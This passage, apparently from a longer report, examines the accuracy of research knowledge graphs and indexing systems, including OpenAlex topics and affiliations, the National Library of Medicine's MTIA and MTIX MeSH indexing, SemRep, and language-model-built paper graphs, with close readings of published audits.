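Only one person made the judgments, so they are open to question. Ciuciu-Kiss and Garijo appear to treat "topic modeling" as an accurate label for OLMo, but topic modelling normally means a technique for finding themes in a collection of documents, and OLMo is a general language model. The label may come from an OpenAlex topic whose name is narrower than the cluster of papers it covers. Other researchers can check such decisions because Ciuciu-Kiss and Garijo published the labels from before and after review as *Parallel SKG Annotations and Gold-Standard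 for 70 AI Papers* (2025).

The OpenAlex figure also combines topics with the older concepts. The study found an average of 12 OpenAlex labels per paper, and a work has at most three topics, so most of the labels were probably concepts. The practice of attaching broader concepts would explain labels such as "meteorology" and "geography" on papers unrelated to either. Both the concepts and the topic assignments in the study are out of date, so its precision of 39% should not be used for OpenAlex's topics in December 2026. The figure is still relevant to datasets that contain the old labels.

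### Using confidence scores

OpenAlex publishes a score with each topic. Ciuciu-Kiss and Garijo consider this an advantage over the other three graphs because users can discard doubtful labels. Their figures include every label regardless of score, so the study does not show how well such filtering works.

The new classifier's scores are easier to use because OpenAlex has calibrated them, so that topics with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. About 64% of works have a topic that scores at least 0.9, and OpenAlex reports that 94.5% of those topics are correct. If OpenAlex used the same standard for the overall figure of 81.7%, only about 59% of the remaining primary topics are correct. A threshold of 0.9 therefore suits someone who needs a reliable sample, but not someone who needs a complete count, because it excludes more than a third of works.

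A threshold can also discard correct labels, because the score is the probability that a topic is the work's *main* subject, not that the work concerns it. A paper equally about two subjects might score 0.5 on each, and a threshold of 0.9 would remove both labels. A second or third topic can also score near zero and still be relevant. The threshold will therefore tend to remove interdisciplinary papers.

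A score threshold chosen for one version of the classifier may not work for another. Rogue Scholar (2025), an archive of science blogs, settled on a minimum score of 0.25 after using the previous OpenAlex classifier on a few hundred blog posts. With the new calibrated scores, a topic scoring 0.25 would be wrong about three times in four.

### Authors, institutions, languages and document types

People often combine a subject search with filters for author, institution, language or document type. OpenAlex's software also infers much of this information. According to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*, the software compares names, co-authors, institutions, research topics, citations and ORCID iDs to decide which papers belong to one author. A wrong institution or topic can therefore contribute to placing a paper in the wrong person's profile.

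Errors can also split one person's work across several profiles. Borrego and Urbano searched for the economist Claudia Goldin, whom OpenAlex's homepage suggested as an example, and found her publications in three profiles. Personal identifiers do not fully solve this. Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, points out that ORCID records contain some mistakes and list a person's papers without stating which author on each paper is that person. OpenAlex explains that in September 2026 it merged profiles that shared an ORCID iD, but that its software can still combine authors who have different iDs.

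Institutional affiliations in OpenAlex can be missing or wrong. According to Borrego and Urbano, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that over 60% of its records lacked some or all institutional information. Borrego and Urbano also describe Bordignon's check of the OpenAlex records for the École des Ponts, a French engineering school. OpenAlex included 93% of the school's known publications, but 24% of the documents it listed for the school belonged to other institutions. Anyone counting the school's publications would need to remove these.

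Even a low error rate can have serious effects when people use the data to screen researchers. OpenAlex examined about 2.5 million affiliation strings linked to 192 organisations on government watch lists, including sanctions lists. It found that 6,191 of them, about a quarter of one per cent, belonged to other organisations. In one case, the software had linked the "System Equipments" division of Asahi Engineering, a Japanese company, to a Chinese entity with a similar name. The check covered only errors caused by similar names, so the full error rate could be higher.

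Chinese-language research is affected by both missing records and wrong labels. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, looked for 1,987 leading Chinese-language journals in OpenAlex and found 734, or 37%. They then compared OpenAlex's coverage of those journals with that of Wanfang Data, a Chinese database, and found that OpenAlex had about 1.5 million of their 6.5 million articles, or 24%. OpenAlex had 70% of the biology journals but only 8% of the literature journals.

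OpenAlex labelled most of the Chinese-language articles as English, so a search restricted to Chinese would miss them and a count of English-language research would wrongly include them. Affiliations and references were also often missing or inaccurate. Another 192,108 articles were in OpenAlex but not listed under their journal's ISSN, usually because OpenAlex had linked them to a source without one. More than 94% of the articles came from MAG, so most of the collection predates OpenAlex.

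The language problem extends beyond Chinese. According to Borrego and Urbano, Céspedes and colleagues checked 6,836 articles by hand and concluded that OpenAlex overstates the number of English works. Priem (2025) announced better language identification in *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex* in November 2025, but gave no error rate.

Document types have improved since July 2026, when OpenAlex introduced a new classifier with about 160 rules. Before then, Borrego and Urbano found 1,751 works with "new editor in chief" in the title, of which OpenAlex classed 74% as articles and only 20% as editorials. The new rules changed the type of 49.6 million works, about a tenth of the catalogue. Rohan Mantena, an engineer at OpenAlex, reports that conference papers rose from 2.8 million to 18.2 million and reviews fell from 4.2 million to 1 million. Before the change, an AI research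 assistant that searched OpenAlex for review articles would have received many works of other types.

The same project used three language models to check the types of 1,000 works. By majority vote, 69.3% of the old types and 78.1% of the new ones were correct. That is a gain of 88 works, but Mantena reports only 43 changes from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. These results are not obviously consistent, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The software labels a work an article when its rules find no usable evidence, so that category is the least informative.

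Duplicate records also affect counts. *17 million duplicate works merged* (Casey M, 2026) reports that OpenAlex merged 17.3 million of them in November 2026. The previous method, which compared titles and authors' names, was right in 76.9% of the cases where it joined two records, compared with 99.1% for the new matcher. The new matcher joins records only when its estimated probability of a match is at least 99%, because a missed duplicate is easier to fix than a wrong merge.

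### How derived datasets inherit errors

OpenAlex is partly derived from other datasets. In *444 million new citations*, Meyer (2026) estimates from a check of about 113,000 references that 92% of OpenAlex's citations are right. If that rate holds for all 3.48 billion citations, about 280 million are wrong. Meyer traces most of the wrong citations to MAG. Others come from Crossref, where publishers register articles and their references. Borrego and Urbano report that Besançon and colleagues examined three journals from one publisher and found that at least 9% of the references registered with Crossref did not appear in the articles. Crossref does not clean the data that publishers supply, so these false references passed into databases that use it.

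The same thing happens to data copied from OpenAlex, such as the old concepts in SemOpenAlex, its linked-data version. A set of AI safety papers selected by OpenAlex topic would likewise omit any that the classifier had assigned to another topic.

Training a new model on the labels makes the errors harder to trace. *bibr paper classifier*, a model that sorts papers by subject, was trained on subject labels derived from OpenAlex's primary topics. For narrower subjects, a confidence threshold of 0.8 gives a precision of 74% but leaves only 36% of papers with a label. That precision measures agreement with the OpenAlex-derived labels, so if OpenAlex put a paper in the wrong subject and the model copied the mistake, the test would count it as correct. A general language model scored much lower against the same labels, but some of its apparent errors may be OpenAlex's mistakes.

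Corrections to topic labels do not necessarily reach existing copies of a graph. When OpenAlex replaced its topic assignments in October 2026, it did not change the date each record was last updated. A program that downloads only records with a new date would therefore keep the old topics and mix them with new ones as further records arrived. OpenAlex advises people who keep copies to reload the whole dataset from the release of 14 October 2026. It has also published the old assignments, as they stood on 5 October, so that researchers can reproduce earlier results.

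## Automatic indexing of the biomedical literature

The National Library of Medicine, like OpenAlex, has changed how it labels papers, and MEDLINE still contains labels from each period. People did all the indexing until 2011. Since April 2022, software has indexed every journal in MEDLINE, and people have reviewed only some of the labels it assigns. Medical librarians depend on these labels for searches meant to find every relevant study, and several have published audits of the software.

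### Medical Subject Headings

MeSH gives each concept one preferred name, called a heading. Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, gives the example of an article that mentions only "heart attacks". A search for the heading Myocardial Infarction will still find the article if it has that heading. Headings should cover only an article's main subjects. A study that excluded people with diabetes should have no diabetes heading, although a search for the word "diabetes" would return it.

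The headings form 16 hierarchies, or trees. An indexer assigns the most specific heading that fits, and PubMed adds the narrower headings from the same tree to a search, so that a search for "central nervous system" also finds articles under "brain". Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs*, point out that a cohort study is one kind of observational study, but MeSH keeps the two labels in different trees. Of the 367,604 articles that had the heading Cohort Studies in January 2026, only 15,961 (4%) also had the label Observational Study, so a search for that label alone misses the other 96%.

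Two groups of labels, check tags and publication types, are especially important for searching. Check tags are 15 headings that describe whom or what a study examined, such as Humans, Animals, Female or Aged. Publication types describe the kind of article, such as a randomised controlled trial.

### From human indexers to MTIX

Human indexers worked from the full text and assigned roughly 10 to 15 terms to each article. From 2002, a program called the Medical Text Indexer suggested terms to them, but they still could not keep up. In the 2021 fiscal year, manually indexed articles waited an average of 145 days, according to the National Library of Medicine. The backlog peaked at over 850,000 articles, according to a National Library of Medicine (2024) presentation. The library let a version of the program called MTIA (Medical Text Indexer-Auto) index eight journals on its own in 2019, then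 40% of journals in 2021 and all of them by April 2022. Indexing now takes about a day.

MTIA searched each article's title and abstract for terms from a dictionary of headings, synonyms and trigger phrases, and ranked the matches by how often and where they occurred. It also took headings from similar articles already in MEDLINE. Hundreds of hand-written rules then adjusted the results. For example, the word "patient" normally triggered the heading Humans, but a rule blocked this in veterinary journals.

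In April 2024 the library replaced MTIA with MTIX (Medical Text Indexer-NeXt Generation), which averages the predictions of three neural networks. The library trained it on millions of articles from 2007 to 2022 to assign the headings that are statistically likely to fit a new article, given its title, abstract, journal and year. The National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024) gives two examples of how it differs from MTIA. MTIX can recognise the concept Hip Fractures in "complex fractures and dislocations of the hip", and does not assign the heading Elephants to an article that mentions "the elephant in the room".

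Neither program reads the full text, because the library's licences with publishers do not allow it. A drug side effect mentioned only in the body of an article may therefore get no heading. MTIX can sometimes predict such a concept from the abstract, but it cannot check the prediction against the full text.

MTIX also has trouble with new headings, because it needs many examples of a heading before it can use it, and the library no longer has people indexing large numbers of articles to supply them. In 2024 the library therefore planned to keep assigning new headings by matching words, much as MTIA did, so the improvement from MTIA to MTIX may not extend to the newest subjects.

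### Missing concepts and misread words

Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, audited MTIA's indexing across all kinds of headings. They drew a random sample of 998 records from February and March 2023 and excluded 287 that had too little information or fell outside clinical health. Before looking at MTIA's headings, two librarians independently read the title and abstract of each remaining record and listed the concepts they would use to search for it.

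Of the 711 records, 334 (47%) had at least one deficiency. The most common was a missing concept, which affected 307 records (43%). For instance, a Canadian study of flu vaccination after heart attacks and other cardiovascular events had no heading for cardiovascular disease. Another 68 records (10%) had a heading that was too broad, and 17 (2%) had a qualifier attached to the wrong heading. Some records had more than one deficiency.

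The 47% is a share of records, so most individual headings could still be right. The librarians were not trained indexers, and they did not check whether the two readers of a record had listed the same concepts. The audit also had no comparison group of human-indexed records, so it cannot show how much worse MTIA was than the people it replaced.

The team also found some strange headings, which they did not count. MTIA assigned Copper to an article about chronic urticaria, a skin condition, probably because the article abbreviated the condition to "CU", the chemical symbol for copper. It assigned Brassica, the cabbage genus, to an article about cauliflower-shaped warts. A study of undernutrition among older adults in Ethiopia received the heading Infant, Newborn. MEDLINE had 275 records on undernutrition in Ethiopian infants and only 26 on older adults, so MTIA probably copied the heading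 from similar articles.

Copying terms from neighbouring articles could spread errors further as more of those articles were indexed automatically. The library says it avoided this in MTIX by training only on articles that people had indexed without MTIA's help.

Wilson checked all 1,705 records that had automatically received the heading Malus, the apple genus, and found that 135 (7.9%) did not concern real apples or apple trees. In 80 of these, "apple" was part of a figure of speech, such as "comparing apples to apples". Another 50 contained a name or technical term, including 23 that referred to the company Apple. Four contained acronyms, and one mentioned Isaac Newton.

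The error rate was 6% for articles from 2020 to 2024, but 56% (35 of 63) for articles from 2015 to 2019. In those earlier years, the library used automatic indexing mainly for comments and backlogged articles, which may have been harder to index from a title and abstract.

MTIX had indexed 82 of the records, all correctly. At the 5% error rate for articles published in 2023, a group of that size would contain about four errors, and the chance of finding none would be below 2%. The improvement is therefore probably real, although a sample of 82 cannot rule out an error rate of 3%. Wilson checked only records that had the heading, so her audit does not cover articles that are about apples but lack it.

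A reader can quickly tell whether an article with the heading Malus concerns apples. Smalheiser and colleagues collect worse results for more abstract or specialised labels. Among articles with the heading Overdiagnosis, 27% were about something else, such as misdiagnosis. The heading Papilledema (a swelling of the optic nerve) was wrong for 41% of the case reports in one study, and 47% of articles labelled as adaptive clinical trials did not use that design.

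These results come from a mixture of human and automatic indexing, so automation cannot fully explain them. Human indexers did much better on randomised controlled trials, a common and well-defined type. Smalheiser and colleagues estimate that the indexers missed about 3% of these trials and wrongly gave the label to about 5% of articles.

### Human studies that a filter removes

Reviewers who want only studies of people often use a filter from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The filter removes every record that has an animal heading and lacks the heading Humans. It therefore keeps an article about people that has no headings, but removes one that also involves animals if the indexing program adds an animal heading and omits Humans.

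In *Filtering failure*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025) tested how often this happens. They ran Cochrane's search for randomised trials on articles from 2021 and 2022, kept only the records that the filter had removed, and looked for human studies among them. They defined human studies broadly, including laboratory work on human cells. In *Still a filtering failure?*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026) repeated the test on MTIX records from May to December 2024. The last column of the table counts only trials in a clinical setting.

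| Indexing method | Records removed | Human studies among them | Clinical randomised trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MTIA, no human review | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.4%) |
| Automatic, with human review | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.2%) |
| Human | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| MTIX, no human review | 2,285 | 25 (1.1%) | 0 |

MTIA lost human studies at about twice the rate of human indexers, and clinical trials at nearly seven times their rate. Many of the lost papers described both an animal study and a human one, a combination that human indexers also had trouble with. Other causes were more typical of a program that matches words. In 32 of MTIA's 205 cases, the abstract mentioned earlier research on animals, a cause that did not appear in the human-indexed group. Another 39 involved animal products, and 17 of these were studies of diet. A few abstracts contained phrases such as "click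 a mouse".

The percentages are shares of the records that the filter removed, most of which were animal studies. The 2025 paper at one point describes the loss as one human study per 100 automatically indexed search results, but the 1.4% is a share of the results removed. The audit did not measure what share of all human trials a reviewer would lose.

MTIX's rate of 1.1% is about a quarter of MTIA's and half that of the human indexers. *Still a filtering failure?* (Ostapyk and Epp, 2025), a conference poster on the same data, adds that none of the 25 lost studies was clinical. The comparison with MTIA is fairly direct, since both groups contain only records that no person had reviewed. The comparison with human indexers is less direct because library staff pay special attention to clinical trials, and a record leaves the unreviewed group once they have reviewed it. Some of MTIX's mistakes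 on trials may therefore have left the sample before the auditors could count them. The samples also come from different years.

The test covers the headings Humans and Animals, on which MTIX does unusually well. In the library's own tests, it had an F1 score of 96% for Humans and 92% for Animals. A good result on these two headings is therefore weak evidence that MTIX does well on headings for diseases, treatments or social questions.

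### The library's own figures

The library scores its software by comparing the software's indexing with earlier human indexing. The precision and recall in the table come from about 32,000 articles, and the F1 scores from a sample of about 40,000.

| Measure | MTIA | MTIX |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision, all terms | 74% | 76% |
| Recall, all terms | 49% | 72% |
| F1, all terms | 58% | 74% |
| F1, check tags | 62% | 87% |
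| F1, publication types | 67% | 88% |

MTIA's low recall fits Amar-Zifkin and colleagues' finding that its main fault was leaving out concepts. The library had tuned it to assign fewer terms so that a larger share would be correct. MTIA typically assigned seven or eight terms, whereas MTIX assigns around 13, close to the number that people used to choose. Nearly all the improvement in F1 comes from MTIX's higher recall.

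The library argues that the raw scores are too harsh, because two indexers often choose different headings for the same article. To test this, it asked indexers to review MTIX's disagreements with the original indexing on 185 articles, using the full text. They judged almost two-thirds of MTIX's extra terms to be as good as the original ones or better, and only 12% plainly wrong. Counting the acceptable terms as correct raised precision on these articles from 72% to 88%. Recall rose only from 67% to 69%, because the indexers agreed that most of the terms MTIX had left out should have been included.

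The National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024) applies these results to the library's larger test and estimates an overall precision of about 90% and a recall of about 77%. Like the check on historical entity links described earlier, this correction can only raise the scores, because the indexers reviewed only disagreements. The review also could not find subjects that both MTIX and the original indexer had missed. Even by this generous estimate, MTIX misses nearly a quarter of the appropriate terms.

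The library also says that MTIX differs from human indexers in much the same way as they differ from one another. This is plausible, but testing it would require a figure for how often two indexers agree, which the presentation does not give. Human inconsistency also limits MTIX because it learned from human choices. It does best on organisms, chemicals, diseases and anatomy, which indexers labelled consistently. It does worse on psychology, sociology, policy and research methods, where it is more likely to leave out a term than to assign a wrong one. Its weakest check tags are those for newborns, adolescents, young adults and people aged 80 and over. Abstracts often give too little information to distinguish these groups from neighbouring age groups.

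Speed is a much more convincing argument for automatic indexing. A search that requires headings misses any article that doesn't have them yet, so the old delay of several months caused a large, temporary loss of recall. A reviewer looking for last month's trials may well find more of them with MTIX's imperfect headings than if perfect ones were added five months later. Older articles would have headings by now under either system, so for them MTIX's errors remain without any advantage in speed.

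There is still little independent evidence on MTIX. In July 2026 Smalheiser and colleagues knew of no independent study of its accuracy, though Wilson's work on 82 records and the conference poster on the Cochrane filter had already covered small parts of this. In *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026) describe a plan to repeat the MTIA audit of main concepts on MTIX records. This time the readers will first agree on the concepts for each record, which fixes one weakness of the earlier audit. As of June 2026, Amar-Zifkin and Landry had not announced results.

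### How much people still correct

In *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 publications on the National Library of Medicine's indexing software, two-thirds of them from researchers at the library. They found large improvements over the period but concluded that MTIX has not fully matched human indexing. They also reported that about a third of records still need human curation to correct inaccuracies and add missed concepts.

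That last figure comes from the library's announcement of MTIX, which says that roughly a third of automatically indexed articles will also go to a human curator. It is easy to misread as an error rate, but the library chooses most of these articles for their importance, including clinical trials, systematic reviews and papers on genes or proteins, and many of them may need no correction. The review makes another mistake by attributing all 135 of Wilson's apple errors to MTIX, which made none of them.

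In *Characterizing curation*, Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026) give a better idea of how often curators make changes. They downloaded all 25,439 records added to PubMed over five days, then downloaded them repeatedly to look for changes. A curator reviewed 1,084 of the automatically indexed records during this time, and the headings changed in 23% of them. Another 110 records switched from automatic to human indexing, and the headings changed in all of them.

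Together these come to about 360 records with new headings, or 1.4% of the sample. This is not an error rate either, because PubMed includes articles outside MEDLINE, which never receive headings, and the count omits any corrections that curators made before the first download. Curators also leave many errors alone. Askin and colleagues report that curators generally add missing headings only within a narrow range and are told to keep an existing term unless they are sure it is wrong. Their review is poorly suited to finding missing concepts, which are the more common error in both the MTIA audit and the library's MTIX figures.

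### What one missing heading does to a systematic search

Systematic reviewers try to find all the studies on a question, so they combine many search terms and record them so that others can repeat the search. How much a missing heading harms the search depends on how the search uses that heading.

Wilson gives the example of "Tackling Metastasis", an editorial in the journal *Nature Cancer*. In May 2025 its headings included Football and Athletic Performance, but none concerned cancer. A search for cancer headings alone would have missed it, while one that also accepted "metastasis" in the title would have found it. Many reviewers therefore search for both headings and title words, although this gives them more irrelevant results to read.

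A program with fairly good recall for single headings can still have poor recall when a search requires several at once. Suppose a reviewer wants articles with headings for a disease, a treatment and an age group. If the indexing program had a 72% chance of assigning each correct heading, and the misses were independent, only 37% (0.72³) of the relevant articles would have all three. At MTIA's average recall of 49%, the figure would be 12%. The real losses are probably smaller, because main subjects may be easier to recognise than minor ones and because misses tend to fall on the same articles.

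Adding text words to a search does not recover articles that an exclusion filter removes. Suppose the abstract of a diet trial describes 200 adult volunteers who drank milk, and the indexing program assigns an animal heading but not Humans. The Cochrane filter will remove the article even if it matches every other part of the search, in both headings and text words. The reviewer will not see it in the results or among the rejected articles, and a program running the same search would also miss it.

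Nobody knows how much this has changed medical conclusions. Askin and colleagues note that hundreds of published reviews used the Cochrane search while MTIA was in operation. Many of MTIA's errors remain in the database because the move to MTIX applied only to new articles. The library has considered using MTIX to reindex some older articles, but this would make earlier searches harder to reproduce. Askin and colleagues advise reviewers to be cautious with any search that relies on headings alone for records from MTIA's period, which for some journals began in 2019.

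Other headings have similar gaps. Askin and colleagues report that use of check tags such as Female, Male and Adult fell sharply while MTIA was in use. A study by Philippopoulos found no record indexed by MTIA with the heading for intersex people, although about 100 should have had it. The errors can also reach other databases, such as Embase, a commercial biomedical index that takes MeSH terms for some MEDLINE journals peripheral to its own subjects.

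### Extracting relations from abstracts

A heading shows what an article is about but not what it found. An article with headings for aspirin and stroke might report that aspirin prevented strokes, that it caused them or that it made no difference. SemRep, another program from the National Library of Medicine, is designed to extract these findings in the form of triples. It links phrases in a sentence to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of biomedical vocabularies, and then uses linguistic rules to find relations such as "treats" or "causes" between those concepts. SemMedDB is a database of the triples SemRep has extracted from PubMed titles and abstracts.

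SemRep's developers, Halil Kilicoglu and colleagues, tested it against hand-annotated sentences in 2020. Under strict scoring, its precision was 0.55, recall 0.34 and F1 0.42. Under relaxed scoring, which accepts some near matches, precision was 0.69, recall 0.42 and F1 0.52. By the strict standard, a text containing 100 statements of the kind SemRep extracts would yield about 34 correct triples and 28 wrong ones. These are old results for a rule-based system and should not be taken as typical of relation extraction now, but they still matter for anyone using SemRep's triples.

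SemRep's largest group of errors came from recognising and linking entities, which it does before looking for relations. It also attached relations to the wrong phrases and misinterpreted the words that signal a relation.

Some drug-discovery projects that use SemMedDB discard triples that come from only one source, because a random misreading is unlikely to produce the same triple twice, whereas several papers will often report a real, well-known effect. The filter is weaker against systematic errors. If SemRep links an ambiguous abbreviation to the wrong drug, it may do so in every paper that uses the abbreviation, and the false triple will then appear well supported. The filter also removes true findings that only one paper has reported, which may be the ones that most interest someone looking for a new use for a drug.

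PubTator 3, a newer service from the same library, uses neural networks to mark genes, diseases, chemicals and other entities in PubMed abstracts and millions of full-text articles, and to extract relations between them. Its developers tested BioREx, its relation-extraction program, in 2023 on BioRED, a set of hand-annotated abstracts, and measured an F1 of 79.6%. This score is not directly comparable with SemRep's 0.42 because the two tests used different texts and different sets of relations. Giustini and colleagues report that in 2025 the library's curators described ambiguous gene names as a persistent problem, and that the curators' comments helped to extend GNorm2, the gene-linking program that PubTator 3 uses, to genes from 135 species of viruses and bacteria.

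## Graphs that language models extract from papers

Many newer graphs are built by language models rather than hand-written rules like SemRep's. A model reads a whole paper and writes out its entities, claims and relations, which a later step merges with those from other papers. *Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such graph, which holds about 1.4 billion claims. Developers often report that only a few per cent of the extracted statements are wrong, but most of these figures exclude missing statements and wrong merges.

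### From a sentence to a triple

Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, built a graph from 2,000 climate papers. One of their examples is a sentence stating that CESM2, a climate model, uses CAM6 as its atmospheric component. A language model turns it into two triples:

- CESM2 – has component – CAM6
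- CAM6 – applies to realm – atmosphere

The language model also gives each entity a type, such as "climate model" or "component", and copies the source sentence as evidence. An ordinary program then tests whether the types fit the relation. If a sentence begins with CAM6 and mentions CESM2 later, the language model might reverse the triple and write "CAM6 – has component – CESM2". The program would reject this triple because a component cannot contain a whole climate model. The test catches a reversed triple only when the two entities have different types. The relation "inherited from" joins two climate models, so the program would accept a reversed triple that uses it.

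Another program checks that the copied evidence appears in the paper. Finally, a smaller language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the evidence supports the triple.

These checks reduced the number of triples from 39,964 to 23,327 and raised the share that were correct from 94.05% to 98.96%. Nearly all the improvement came from the final check. The checks also removed about 14,500 correct triples, or 39% of all the correct ones, mostly because the graph's rules did not allow them. For example, one paper states that the climate model MRI-CGCM3 produces a certain wind variable, but the rules allow only a component to produce a variable.

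Gemini 2.5 Flash both filtered the triples and scored the result, so it could have missed the same errors twice. Three annotators accepted 625 of 631 surviving triples (99.0%) by majority vote, which suggests that this had little effect. But they compared each triple only with its copied evidence, and they saw the triples as first extracted, before the program linked them to the graph. Neither the model's score nor the annotators' score covers errors in merging.

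### Normalization and merging

Normalization means giving different names for the same thing one standard form. In the climate graph, "precipitation" becomes "pr", the standard code for that variable. The program matches the names of climate models by spelling, because ACCESS-ESM1 and ACCESS-ESM1.5 are different models. For many other entities, it compares numerical representations of meaning and links two entities automatically if their similarity is at least 0.80. If the similarity is between 0.55 and 0.80, a language model chooses among the closest candidates. An entity that matches nothing can become a new node. If two papers state the same fact about the same nodes, the graph stores one edge that lists both papers.

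To choose the threshold, Acharya and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of possible links. The model rejected 43 (7%) of the 636 links with a similarity between 0.80 and 0.85, all of which the program would have made automatically. If the model was right, the error rate for links just above the threshold is several times the error rate for triples.

In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes merges within small groups of similar mentions. An ordinary program then carries out the merges and logs each one so that people can inspect it.

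The Large Knowledge Model avoids false merges by combining two claims only if they have exactly the same wording, type and parameters. Two papers that report the same finding in different words therefore produce two separate claims. The system groups similar claims to help with searching, but counting the papers attached to a single claim would underestimate its support.

*NLP-AKG* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2025) merges names more freely in its graph of 60,826 papers on language processing. It uses K-means clustering to sort the names of tasks, datasets and metrics into a fixed number of groups, then gives each group its most frequent name. Different datasets would merge if there were too few groups, and two spellings of one name could stay separate if there were too many. The paper reports no error rate for this step.

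Citations can also narrow the set of contributions a language model has to search. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (Jansen, 2026) links 6 million research contributions, extracted from 655,000 papers, to the earlier contributions they build on. For example, one paper on "entailment trees", which lay out the steps of an argument, cites another paper for the idea of drawing a conclusion from several premises. A language model finds the matching contribution by searching only those of the cited paper, instead of all 6 million. It can make the link only if the cited paper is in the graph.

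Normalization can go wrong more often than extraction. *FIRME* (2026) tested several extraction programs on documents for investors. With GPT-5.4-mini, one program had a hallucination rate of 5.87% (relationships whose quotation or target entity could not be traced to the source) and a normalization error rate of 22.16%. A stronger model may help, since both rates were just over 3% with Claude Opus 4.6 on investor calls. Results may differ for scientific papers, but a low hallucination rate is not evidence of accurate normalization.

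### Four audits

The table summarises checks of four graphs. The third graph is a leaderboard for graph learning (machine learning on networks). *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) built it by extracting 27,723 test results from 885 papers.

| Graph | Sample | Method of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Knowledge Model | 3,904 objects (claims, questions and so on) from 100 papers | Experts reviewed the objects that a language model had flagged | 0.97% hallucinated |
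| NLP-AKG | 100 papers | People checked the extracted items | 94% of entities and 93% of relations between papers correct |
| Graph-learning leaderboard | 10 papers | Comparison with manual annotation | Precision 99.2%, recall 63.9% |
| Scientific Contribution Graph: contributions | 25 papers | Comparison with a list by the system's designer | 91% found |
| Scientific Contribution Graph: edges | 250 edges | Two language models judged each edge | 4% or 12% wrong, depending on the judge |

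NLP-AKG's 94% is an average over 15 categories. Five of these, such as title and author, came from the papers' metadata and were almost always right. The ten categories that the language model extracted average 92%. The lowest are 85% for a paper's innovations and 78% for its results, which are probably what a research assistant would most need when comparing methods. The 93% for relations measures how well an older model called XLNet classified existing citation links, which is a narrower task than open-ended extraction. XLNet only had to decide whether one paper used another's work directly or addressed a related task.

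Ritzert's test is the most complete of the four because it compares the whole output for ten papers with a manual annotation. The leaderboard missed 36% of the results, which lowered its F1 to 78% despite near-perfect precision. Much of the loss came from an overly strict check of whether results were comparable. The language model had found 96.1% of the datasets, but this check reduced the figure to 62.1%. The precision is somewhat inflated because Ritzert first removed rows already known to be incompatible. Missing results are a serious fault in a leaderboard because any of them could be the best score.

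Jansen's 91% is a share of all the valid contributions that either the designer or the software found, including 64 that the designer had not listed. The software missed 22 of the 163 contributions on the designer's own list, so its recall against that list was about 87%. When a second expert, who had no part in the project, repeated the exercise on 25 other papers, the reported figure was 94%, which suggests that the designer's involvement had not inflated the first result.

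The accuracy of the edges is less certain. GPT-5.5 judged 4% of the sampled edges wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 judged 12% wrong, but only 3% were judged wrong by both. The graph has 36 million edges, so the two estimates imply 1.6 million and 4.3 million errors. Jansen reports no human check of the disputed edges.

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a graph that connects techniques in AI papers to code, and its links were also less accurate than its nodes. Human reviewers accepted 89% of the techniques, and all the code ran, but only 75% of the links joined a technique to code that matched it exactly. In most of the other links, the code covered more than the technique.

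### Why the error rates look so low

SemRep's strict precision of 55% was far below most of the figures in the table. Some of the improvement is real, because a language model can use the whole paper, not just one sentence, to work out what an abbreviation means.

The tests are also easier. SemRep's developers compared its output with everything that annotators had marked in the text. Most audits of the newer graphs check only whether each extracted statement is correct, so a system that extracts a few obvious facts and misses the rest can score very well. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure omissions, and Lan and colleagues disregarded them. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that 2.4% of the triples extracted by a research assistant were anomalous, but this figure also excludes omissions.

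Measuring omissions takes a lot of work, because someone has to list every relevant statement in a paper. Acharya and colleagues did not attempt this for triples, but they compared their extracted entities with lists that researchers had submitted to a climate database for 139 of their own papers. The software found 90% of the listed entities that appeared in the papers' text. It found 97% of the climate models but only 55% of the "activities", which are coordinated modelling projects. About half the listed entities did not appear in the text, so even a list by a paper's own authors is an imperfect gold standard for extraction.

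Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content*, used a much harder test. They marked the relations between entities in 305 abstracts on language processing, then had models classify 15,575 pairs of entities, about 90% of which had no relation. GPT-5 mini, a small model that is now old, had a precision of 21%, a recall of 64% and an F1 of 24%, averaged equally over the relation types and the "no relation" category. T5, an older open model that they trained on the annotations, had an F1 of 74%.

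These scores are not directly comparable with the audits, because GPT-5 mini had to give an answer for every pair, including thousands that a model writing its own list of triples would leave out. Still, a model that writes mostly correct triples when it chooses what to extract may do much worse when it has to decide whether two particular entities are related. A research assistant needs this information to check a specific hypothesis.

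### Errors that the judging model misses

In the audit of the Large Knowledge Model, experts saw only the objects that a language model had flagged. If it had overlooked an error, the experts had no chance to find it. The confirmed rate is therefore roughly:

confirmed rate = true rate × share of errors that the judge flags

If the judge flagged every error, the true rate would be 0.97%. If it flagged half, the rate would be 1.9%.

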